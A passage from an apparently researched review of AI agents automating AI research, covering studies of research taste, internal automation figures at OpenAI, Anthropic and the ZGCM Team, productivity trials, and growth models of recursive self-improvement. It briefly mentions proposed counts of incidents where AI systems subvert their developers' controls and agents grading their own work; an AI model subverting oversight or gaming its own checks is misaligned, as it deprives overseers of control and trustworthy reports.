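The scientists in that study had already chosen the research direction. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well models make that choice. Six recent models read new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper. They ranked the experiments and estimated the chance that each would reach a threshold they had set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results.

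The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. An agent's top choice matched the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, and that experiment tended to be the most obvious one.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

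where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the experiment reached its threshold and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the average success rate on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well. The agents' extra reading and searching therefore gave them no measurable advantage in predicting their own experiments.

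These results suggest that agents have some research judgement but gain little from their own preparation. The results don't show how agents compare with people, because Kanke had no human researchers rank the experiments and every verdict came from a model.

The wording of the instructions can also influence which research questions an agent proposes. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) asked agents to find their own questions in computer science. In one run, 7 of 15 candidates were about compression, storage or caching, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage and computing. When Fujimura stopped naming a field and suggested societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about those. This was not a controlled test, because other parts of the instructions also changed, but it suggests that a person who writes one sentence about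 the research area may still set much of the agenda.

### Papers that passed review

AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 its developers entered three papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another leading conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as they had agreed beforehand. This success with human reviewers is compatible with the two rejections at the level of NeurIPS in the shadow evaluations, because workshops usually have a lower bar than main conferences and, as Fujimura points out, people had selected the most promising output to submit.

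Later papers rely heavily on AI reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer now rates the average AI Scientist paper as close to borderline for a workshop. That reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66% on recent papers, where guessing would give 50%. *FARS* (2026) used a different automated reviewer, and only 1.8% of its 165 papers reached the acceptance threshold. In *MLReplicate* (2026), human reviewers were much more critical than the automated ones. High marks from an AI reviewer are therefore weak evidence that a paper is good.

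*ScientistTwo* (2026), a system from Google, is harder to dismiss. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems taken from conference papers, and AI reviewers scored its papers above the average accepted paper. One of those AI reviewers had also recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluations, but Gusev and Bernal Neira report that nine human reviewers judged 33 of the ScientistTwo papers to be as good as accepted ones. The system ran its experiments with Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed in the shadow evaluations, but it spent more money. It cost an average of about $3,800 per problem in an analysis of 33 problems, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations used less than half of their $3,000 in language-model credit.

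The harness also differed, as did the problems. Every ScientistTwo problem came with a dataset and a metric that a program could compute. Researchers could isolate the effect of the metric by giving the same agent the same questions, harness and budget, with and without a metric chosen by the original authors. If the metric made most of the difference, the agent would mainly have lacked a way to tell whether it was making progress.

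### When no program can score the answer

Agents can solve very hard problems when a program can check their work, as in mathematics. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, and the proof assistant Lean verified the argument. This was far harder than writing an acceptable paper about personas, so difficulty alone can't explain why agents failed to write one. Lean rejects invalid steps in a proof, but a badly chosen experiment still produces a number that looks like a result.

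Even in mathematics, someone has to decide whether the computer checked the right statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a case in which Lean accepted a theorem that was true only because the class of objects it described contained just the zero function, which a human reviewer noticed. People also have to judge whether a correct theorem is worth having, because Lean can't check that.

Developers could make more research resemble these problems by giving agents metrics to improve. But choosing a metric often means deciding what matters about a question, and a poor choice can waste all the work that follows. The word lists in the Personas study were also a metric, but improving the score would not have improved the research.

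Developers could also train agents on the verdicts of AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because their reviewers consistently rejected bad drafts. However, the study had no good drafts, and the reviewers might have rejected good ones too. Before using such reviewers for training, developers would need to show that the reviewers can also recognise good research, including research that succeeds in an unexpected way.

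## How much of the work AI does at three developers

Organisations that train language models use agents every day, and three of them (the ZGCM Team, OpenAI and Anthropic) have published figures on how much of the work these agents do. In all three accounts, agents do a large share of the routine work, while people still choose most of what to try. How much this has sped up research is much less certain, because most of the figures measure activity or rely on people's estimates of their own productivity.

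### How the ZGCM Team uses agents

*ZGCM-1*, from September 2026, gives the most complete account, following one model from raw data to deployment. Each researcher directs several agents, and all the agents share one harness. The harness collects scripts, checklists and debugging notes from completed jobs so that other agents can reuse them. It also collects decisions and plans from meetings. An in-house platform called ZGent summarises the meetings and passes the resulting tasks to agents.

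To clean a dataset, an agent starts from a list of quality requirements. It writes filtering scripts, runs them and checks the statistics of the text that remains. If the text fails a requirement, the agent changes the filtering rules and tries again. For data meant to teach reasoning, a stronger model also audits the output, and people check samples of it.

Agents operate much of the computing cluster too. The team and its agents built tools for starting machines, submitting training runs and reading logs. An agent can launch an experiment and, if it crashes, work out why from the logs, change the settings and start it again. In one case, agents measured how data moved from storage into the training program and rearranged the process. The team says the agents did this without help and that it made training substantially faster, but gives no figure for the speedup.

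Agents needed more supervision when they helped build the team's in-house test of short probes. Language models proposed questions and drafted the scoring code, while researchers settled disagreements and looked for patterns in the failures. Models could not revise the test well enough on their own, because they could repeat earlier assumptions or miss errors they shared. This makes reliable scoring harder, since an agent that writes tests for its own work may miss the same problems in both.

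### Ninety-nine ratings

Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on the five-level autonomy scale. The team then agreed on one level for each kind of task. The table gives the average of the nine ratings, with L1 counted as 1 and L5 as 5.

| Task | Average | Range | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | 4.0 | L3 to L5 | L4 |
| Deployment engineering | 3.8 | L2 to L4 | L4 |
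| Design of operators (basic calculations on the chip) | 3.7 | L3 to L4 | L3 |
| Management of the computing platform | 3.6 | L2 to L4 | L3 |
| Model evaluation | 3.6 | L1 to L4 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 3.2 | L1 to L4 | L3 |
| Synthetic data generation | 3.1 | L3 to L4 | L3 |
| Data cleaning | 2.6 | L2 to L3 | L3 |
| Design of training and inference software | 2.6 | L2 to L3 | L3 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2.0 | L1 to L3 | L2 |
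| Model architecture design | 1.9 | L1 to L3 | L2 |

An agent at L4 in experimentation gets a research objective and a resource limit, then plans, runs, repairs and analyses a series of experiments. An agent at L2 in architecture design fills in established templates and runs variants that people have specified. This gap is consistent with the results of AI4AI-Bench, where most submissions changed how training was run but not how the model learns.

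The contributors applied the scale differently. One contributor's ratings average 3.7 and another's 2.2, although both worked on the same project. For model evaluation, the first chose L4 and the second L1. The exact levels therefore don't mean much, but the order of the tasks is more reliable. All nine contributors rated experimentation above both architecture design and learning algorithm design.

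The team seems to have been cautious when it agreed on the final levels. For example, seven of the nine contributors put model evaluation at L4, but the team settled on L3. Only one of the 99 ratings is L5.

Because the scale measures only autonomy, the ratings don't show how much time the agents saved, and agents may save more time on a task rated L2 than on one rated L4. The team writes that agents "drastically compressed iteration cycles", but it did not compare the project with similar work done without agents.

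### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how often agents finish the work its researchers give them, the first in September 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026) and the second in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

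In September, OpenAI described how it produces such figures. An AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents. It estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, looks for evidence of the outcome, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain.

This last step probably favours tasks with a clear result. If an agent is asked to repair a crashed training run, later records will show whether the run finished, but they may not show whether an agent was right about which of two ideas was more promising. The success rate would then mostly measure performance on tasks like the repair, and very little of it would reflect research judgement.

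The September figures also counted a task as successful even if a researcher stepped in. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. The November figures count only what agents finished on their own, so they are a better guide to autonomy.

Success rates differ greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but in 25% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. An agent would succeed in 52% of its tasks if half were monitoring and half were inference code, and in about 66% if three-quarters were monitoring.

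OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, as The Rundown AI points out, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. But researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Sorting tasks by how long a person would need to do them only partly corrects for these changes. OpenAI could settle the question by giving a sample of the March tasks to the October agents.

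Differences in the tasks and models may explain why the ZGCM Team put deployment at L4 while the rate for inference code was low. The team's deployment category covers packaging a model, compressing it, releasing it in stages and undoing a bad release. They rated the design of training and inference software separately, and its average was only 2.6. Serving a 7-billion-parameter research model is also much easier than serving OpenAI's models to the public.

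### The automated research intern

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

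The intern is a weaker milestone than its name suggests. A month after the announcement, agents working alone still failed about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate. For the same reason, it would be hard to show that OpenAI had missed the goal. A clearer target for 2028 would specify in advance the tasks, the required success rate and how much help the system may have.

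OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents wrote for its researchers. By itself, that is weak evidence for OpenAI's claim, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

Interviews for the November report are more informative. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers said that the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about agents' research judgement, although one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If the account of GPT-6.2 Astra is right, agents have begun to contribute where the ZGCM Team found them weakest.

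### What the spending shows

OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August and $2,400 a day by October. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its infrastructure. OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges customers, so its own costs may be much lower. The amounts also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the work is the same.

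OpenAI also adds up the hours that agents run. In October, they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in August. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions that the August figure doesn't amount to three extra researchers, because an agent that spends six hours pursuing the wrong bug still adds six hours to the total.

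Some of OpenAI's simpler observations are more convincing. The number of posts fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for such questions had fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. Researchers are unlikely to stop asking colleagues unless they are getting usable answers elsewhere, so agents are probably solving real problems with the company's infrastructure.

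The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably, and with more computing power, researchers would run more experiments even without agents.

### Lines of code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared code base in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the amount had been steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code, according to The Decoder.

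These two figures are closely related. If engineers wrote as much code by hand as before and Claude wrote the rest, an eightfold rise in the amount of code would put Claude's share at 87.5%. A share above 90% is therefore roughly what we should expect from that rise, and it adds little evidence of higher productivity.

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. For example, an agent on the bird project could add thousands of lines of charts and reports that nobody would have paid an engineer to write.

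Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job, so speeding it up has a limited effect, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel. If coding takes 40% of the working day and AI makes it instantaneous, the engineer can do at most about 1.7 times as much work (1/(1 − 0.4)), however many lines the AI writes. The gain would be smaller if engineers had to spend more time reading and correcting the AI's code.

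### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure that covers all of the company's AI research and development, including work that produces no code. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator then assigned a level of automation.

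The levels come from the research group Epoch AI and run from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, meaning it does most of the work from a broad instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but none of it reached AL5.

The index weights tasks by how much time people spend on them, so a week of analysis counts for more than a five-minute check. The results still depend on where the levels begin and end. If Claude went from doing slightly less than half of each task in a category to slightly more than half, the whole category could move into the AI-led group. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may therefore look more abrupt than the change in Claude's abilities.

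A bigger weakness is that Claude makes many of the judgements. If it consistently overrates AI's contribution, collecting more tasks won't correct the error. Experienced engineers could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, which would show how far to trust Claude's other ratings.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are shares of different totals. Anthropic estimates the share of all its research and development work that AI leads. OpenAI counts successes among the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and it separates them by length. A company could have a high success rate on delegated tasks and still delegate very little.

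### How well people judge their own productivity

Researchers' survey estimates of how much faster they work with AI may be wrong. The best evidence for this is a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

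Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to reduce their working time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had saved them 20%.

Those tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The error in the developers' estimates is more relevant. They misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, and their estimates were hardly more accurate after they had done the work.

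METR (2025) then examined the code that agents of that period wrote for 18 real tasks from two large projects. The code often worked but wasn't ready to use, because it lacked tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. This may help explain why AI can seem to save time when it doesn't, since working code appears quickly and the repairs come later. It also suggests that automatic scoring can overrate agents, which is a reason to check what OpenAI's classifier counts as a success.

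In newer data from METR (2026), developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. By then, many developers were leaving out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain may well be larger. The same problem will affect any trial that asks people to give up AI altogether.

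Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence in its risk assessments. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the number of people surveyed and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

Later, Anthropic's staff estimated that the Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions that estimate, partly because a true fourfold gain would, on its assumptions, already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its overall pace of progress. Its guess is that a fivefold speedup of research labour would be enough to double the pace. Anthropic said that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it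 observed, or about 40-fold.

OpenAI instead asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If output were proportional to the number of people, six people with agents would do the work of ten without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. This is far below the fourfold gain at Anthropic.

The two companies use different models and their staff do different work, but the form of the question probably matters too. People may be more careful when they think about losing four colleagues out of ten than when they name a multiple. Nobody at OpenAI had to make the trade, though, so this answer is also just an opinion.

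### Proposals for better measures

Benchmarks can't easily replace these internal figures. METR (2026) notes that most tests of agents on training algorithms either have no human baseline or compare agents only with people who had eight or 40 hours. The test problems are also often unlike the work on the largest models. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise finds the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. The public relies almost entirely on voluntary and patchy releases by companies. CSET recommends collecting indicators more systematically and making them available through carefully designed transparency measures.

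One obstacle is that companies divide up the work differently. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of the tasks in AI research and development, modelled on O*NET, the US database of occupations. Researchers could use the list to sort records of AI use, or to ask people how much AI helps with each task. Epoch AI acknowledges that the list alone would not be enough to monitor or forecast automation.

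OpenAI has already used this list to sort its agents' output, under the headings decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's levels of automation. Despite the shared vocabulary, the two companies' numbers aren't yet comparable, because OpenAI counted the text that agents wrote, while Anthropic weighted tasks by human working time. Both companies could publish both measures for each heading.

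*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a wider set of measures for companies, governments and outside groups to track. One is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on things such as computing power instead of wages. This share should rise if AI replaces some of the researchers' work. For example, if a company spends $1,600 a day on a researcher and $2,400 a day on the AI they use, the capital share is 60%, leaving out all other costs.

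But training runs and experiments also use computing power, so a company that buys more chips will see its capital share rise even if people do the same work as before. Another proposed measure, how researchers divide their time, would help to tell these cases apart. If agents are taking over the coding, researchers should be spending fewer hours on it and more on choosing experiments or checking results. The proposal also includes counts of incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI's November report has sections on the cost of agents relative to labour and on researchers' time, so some of these measures are already feasible.

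Developers could also avoid the problem METR encountered by running experiments that don't require researchers to work without AI. A company could give randomly chosen teams its newest model a month before the others. It could then compare how many useful results the teams produced, as judged by people who didn't know which model each team had used. This would measure only the newest model's benefit over the previous one, but it wouldn't depend on researchers' estimates of their own speed.

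The most important outcome is the speed of research itself, which outsiders have begun to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal test results, data on computing use and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate also doesn't show what caused the increase, and progress on well-defined tasks may not extend to vaguer ones.

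Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Outside access still gave a more precise figure than the public had. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

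## Whether the gains would compound

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier rate. This speedup would compound only if the faster research produced AI that sped up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Simple growth models define the threshold for compounding, and current estimates fall on both sides of it. The biggest disagreement is over how much more AI researchers would achieve without more computing power.

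### The limit set by work that people still do

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 80% of the work and does it ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

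Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so AI can make it at most five times faster. The table shows how the limit changes as AI takes over more of the work.

| Share of the work AI does | Speedup if AI is ten times faster | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

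Once AI is fast, reducing the share of work left to people helps more than making the AI faster still. In the 80% case, doubling the AI's speed raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 4.2, while halving the share left to people raises it to 5.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into a growth model in which efficiency gains get more AI research out of each chip and capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do.

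The same arithmetic can also support an optimistic conclusion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, point out that people would move to whatever work remained. If AI could do 95% of the tasks, the last 5% would get 20 times as much human effort as today. This works well for tasks that are easy to divide among many people, but badly for a task like deciding whether to start an expensive training run, because 20 people won't make that decision 20 times faster than one.

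### A model of compounding

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research. Economists have a standard model of technological progress that applies here. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling $A$ doubles the amount of research that AI can do on the same chips. Let $L$ be the research effort. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

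The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

When people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it on a fixed number of chips, $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, so we can replace $L$ with $A$:

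$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{\lambda} A^{-\beta} = A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The usual way to compare $\lambda$ and $\beta$ is by their ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if $r$ is above 1, stays constant if $r$ is exactly 1, and falls if $r$ is below 1.

Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta - \lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table compares three cases in which $\beta$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

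| $\lambda$ | $r$ | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% less than the last | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Same as the last | 60 months |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 11% more than the last | 100 months |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. Real growth can't do this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow it long before it becomes infinite, which would produce an S-shaped curve. Eth and Davidson also expect $r$ to fall toward zero as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no reason why the first AI that can do all AI research would already be close to those limits.

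The ratio $r$ determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 1. With that assumption, an $r$ of 0.7 makes each doubling take 35% longer than the last instead of 11%, and an $r$ of 3 makes each doubling take 37% less time. Progress that is slowing down can still be very fast for a while. If the first doubling takes one month and $r$ is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

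### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate $r$ from the period when people did all the research. If $A$ grew at a steady rate, then $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ must have stayed constant, which is possible only if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } L}$$

$r$ is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If bird classifiers doubled in efficiency every nine months and the research effort behind them doubled every twelve months, $r$ would be about 1.3.

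Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields. All but the last come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They then raise these figures. Improvements to post-training and harnesses multiply the gains from better training, so they might double $r$. New capabilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess for $r$ is roughly 1 to 4.

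The two doublings are plausible but largely guesswork. Without them, the most relevant estimate is the one for image recognition, and its range includes values below 1. That estimate measures effort by the number of people publishing in the field. It also concerns the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using one. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the process in more detail but draws heavily on the same estimates, so it is not independent support.

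### How fast algorithms are improving

The growth of $A$ is uncertain even for recent language models. Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for pre-training at small scale to tenfold for the whole process. Genewein and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues put the figure at about sixfold in 2025, using a method that combines many benchmarks into one scale. At a sixfold rate, a model that needs 600 chips to train this year would need 100 next year, and training efficiency would double every 4.6 months.

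Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly, by estimating how much of a gain in capability came from extra training compute and attributing the rest to better methods. Errors in the compute figures therefore distort the estimate of algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models, and that better algorithms account for most of the recent gains. If those overestimates have grown over time, this method underestimates algorithmic progress.

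Kaplan also said that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Both claims can be true, because researchers use compute to find better algorithms. For the same reason, fast algorithmic progress in the past doesn't show that progress would stay fast if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability $C$ depends on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ as follows:

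$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until there is more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress also depended on compute in this way, though less strictly. If so, AI researchers on fixed hardware could make a series of excellent discoveries that their company couldn't use until it had more compute.

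### Whether researchers can replace compute

The simple model counts research effort as a single quantity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, divide it into compute for experiments, $K$, and the labour of researchers, $L$. They combine the two with a formula that economists often use:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}}$$

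Here $F$ is the effective research effort, $\gamma$ is the weight of compute, and $\sigma$ measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Suppose the two have equal weight, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more compute. If $\sigma$ is 2, effective effort rises about 30-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it less than doubles, and it would not more than double even with unlimited researchers.

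If $\sigma$ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever $r$ is above 1, as in the simple model. If $\sigma$ is below 1, compute caps the effort, and progress can accelerate without limit only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

One estimate of $\sigma$ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies shifted strongly toward compute as a result, compute and researchers must be good substitutes. This method gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58.

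Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and such experiments have become more expensive even though each calculation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu changed only their measure of compute, to the number of these experiments it could run, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

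The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had spent 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The assumption especially weakens the second result, because it means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes.

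Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could work around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Careful researchers can avoid bugs, stop unpromising runs early and learn from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Researchers could also concentrate on harnesses and fine-tuning, which need less compute.

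Whitfill and Wu respond to the argument that experiments will need less compute by pointing out that better algorithms also make the best models effectively larger. If experiments have to keep up with those models, a fixed supply of chips can run only as many experiments as before. Which side is right therefore depends on how well results from small models predict results from large ones. The work described so far gives mixed evidence. The ZGCM Team successfully chose its data mixture with a 0.3-billion-parameter model, but several agents found improvements on low-compute tests that didn't hold up elsewhere.

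### Losses and delays before a finding is used

Even a good finding has to reach the next model before it can help with further research. It may fail in a larger test, wait months for the next training run, or sit in a queue because nobody has time to review it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds such losses and delays to the growth model. The result is a number like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an infection is spreading:

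$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{h}$$

The gain $a$ is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if every improvement reached the next system. $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that remains after the development process, and $h$ is the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. If $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that total more than the original, and the gains compound.

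If nothing is lost, $\chi$ is 1 and $\mathcal{R}$ equals the simple model's $r$, with $a$ corresponding to $\lambda$ and $h$ to $\beta$. In the earlier table's accelerating case, $r$ was 1.2. If a fifth of the gain is lost on the way to the next model, $\mathcal{R}$ falls to 0.96 and progress slows down. A laboratory near the dividing line could move to either side of it by changing how it tests and adopts its agents' findings.

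Delay works differently. Suppose a laboratory gets a small head start in capability, $\xi$. According to the model, it changes over time as

$$\dot{\xi}(t) = -v h\,\xi(t) + v \chi a\,\xi(t - \tau)$$

where $v$ is the current speed of progress and $\tau$ is the delay before an improvement helps with research. The first term shrinks the head start because the laboratory has reached harder problems sooner. The second enlarges it because the laboratory has better AI to work with. The speed $v$ multiplies both terms, so working faster doesn't affect which is larger. This is why rapid progress alone is poor evidence of compounding.

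The delay does limit how fast the head start can grow. However quickly the laboratory works, the growth rate can't exceed $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$. With an $\mathcal{R}$ of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a head start would take at least 1.9 years to double. To double it sooner, the laboratory would have to shorten its development cycle or raise $\mathcal{R}$.

Burtsev also considers laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.7 alone, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they reach 1.1, so gains compound across the pair even though they would not in either laboratory alone. Measurements from a single company could therefore miss compounding in the field as a whole.

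There are no good measurements of $a$, $\chi$ or $h$, so Burtsev uses invented values to compare possible futures. With no feedback from AI to AI research, going from human-level to far superhuman AI takes 72 years in the model. The strongest feedback reduces this to less than six months. Weak feedback, with $\mathcal{R}$ always below 1, still brings superhuman AI forward by 22 years. This last result illustrates that AI can speed up research a great deal without the gains compounding, though none of these numbers are forecasts.

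### How close current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for September 2026. People still do part of the research, so a doubling of $A$ does not yet double research effort. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$r \times m \times 6.5 > 1$$

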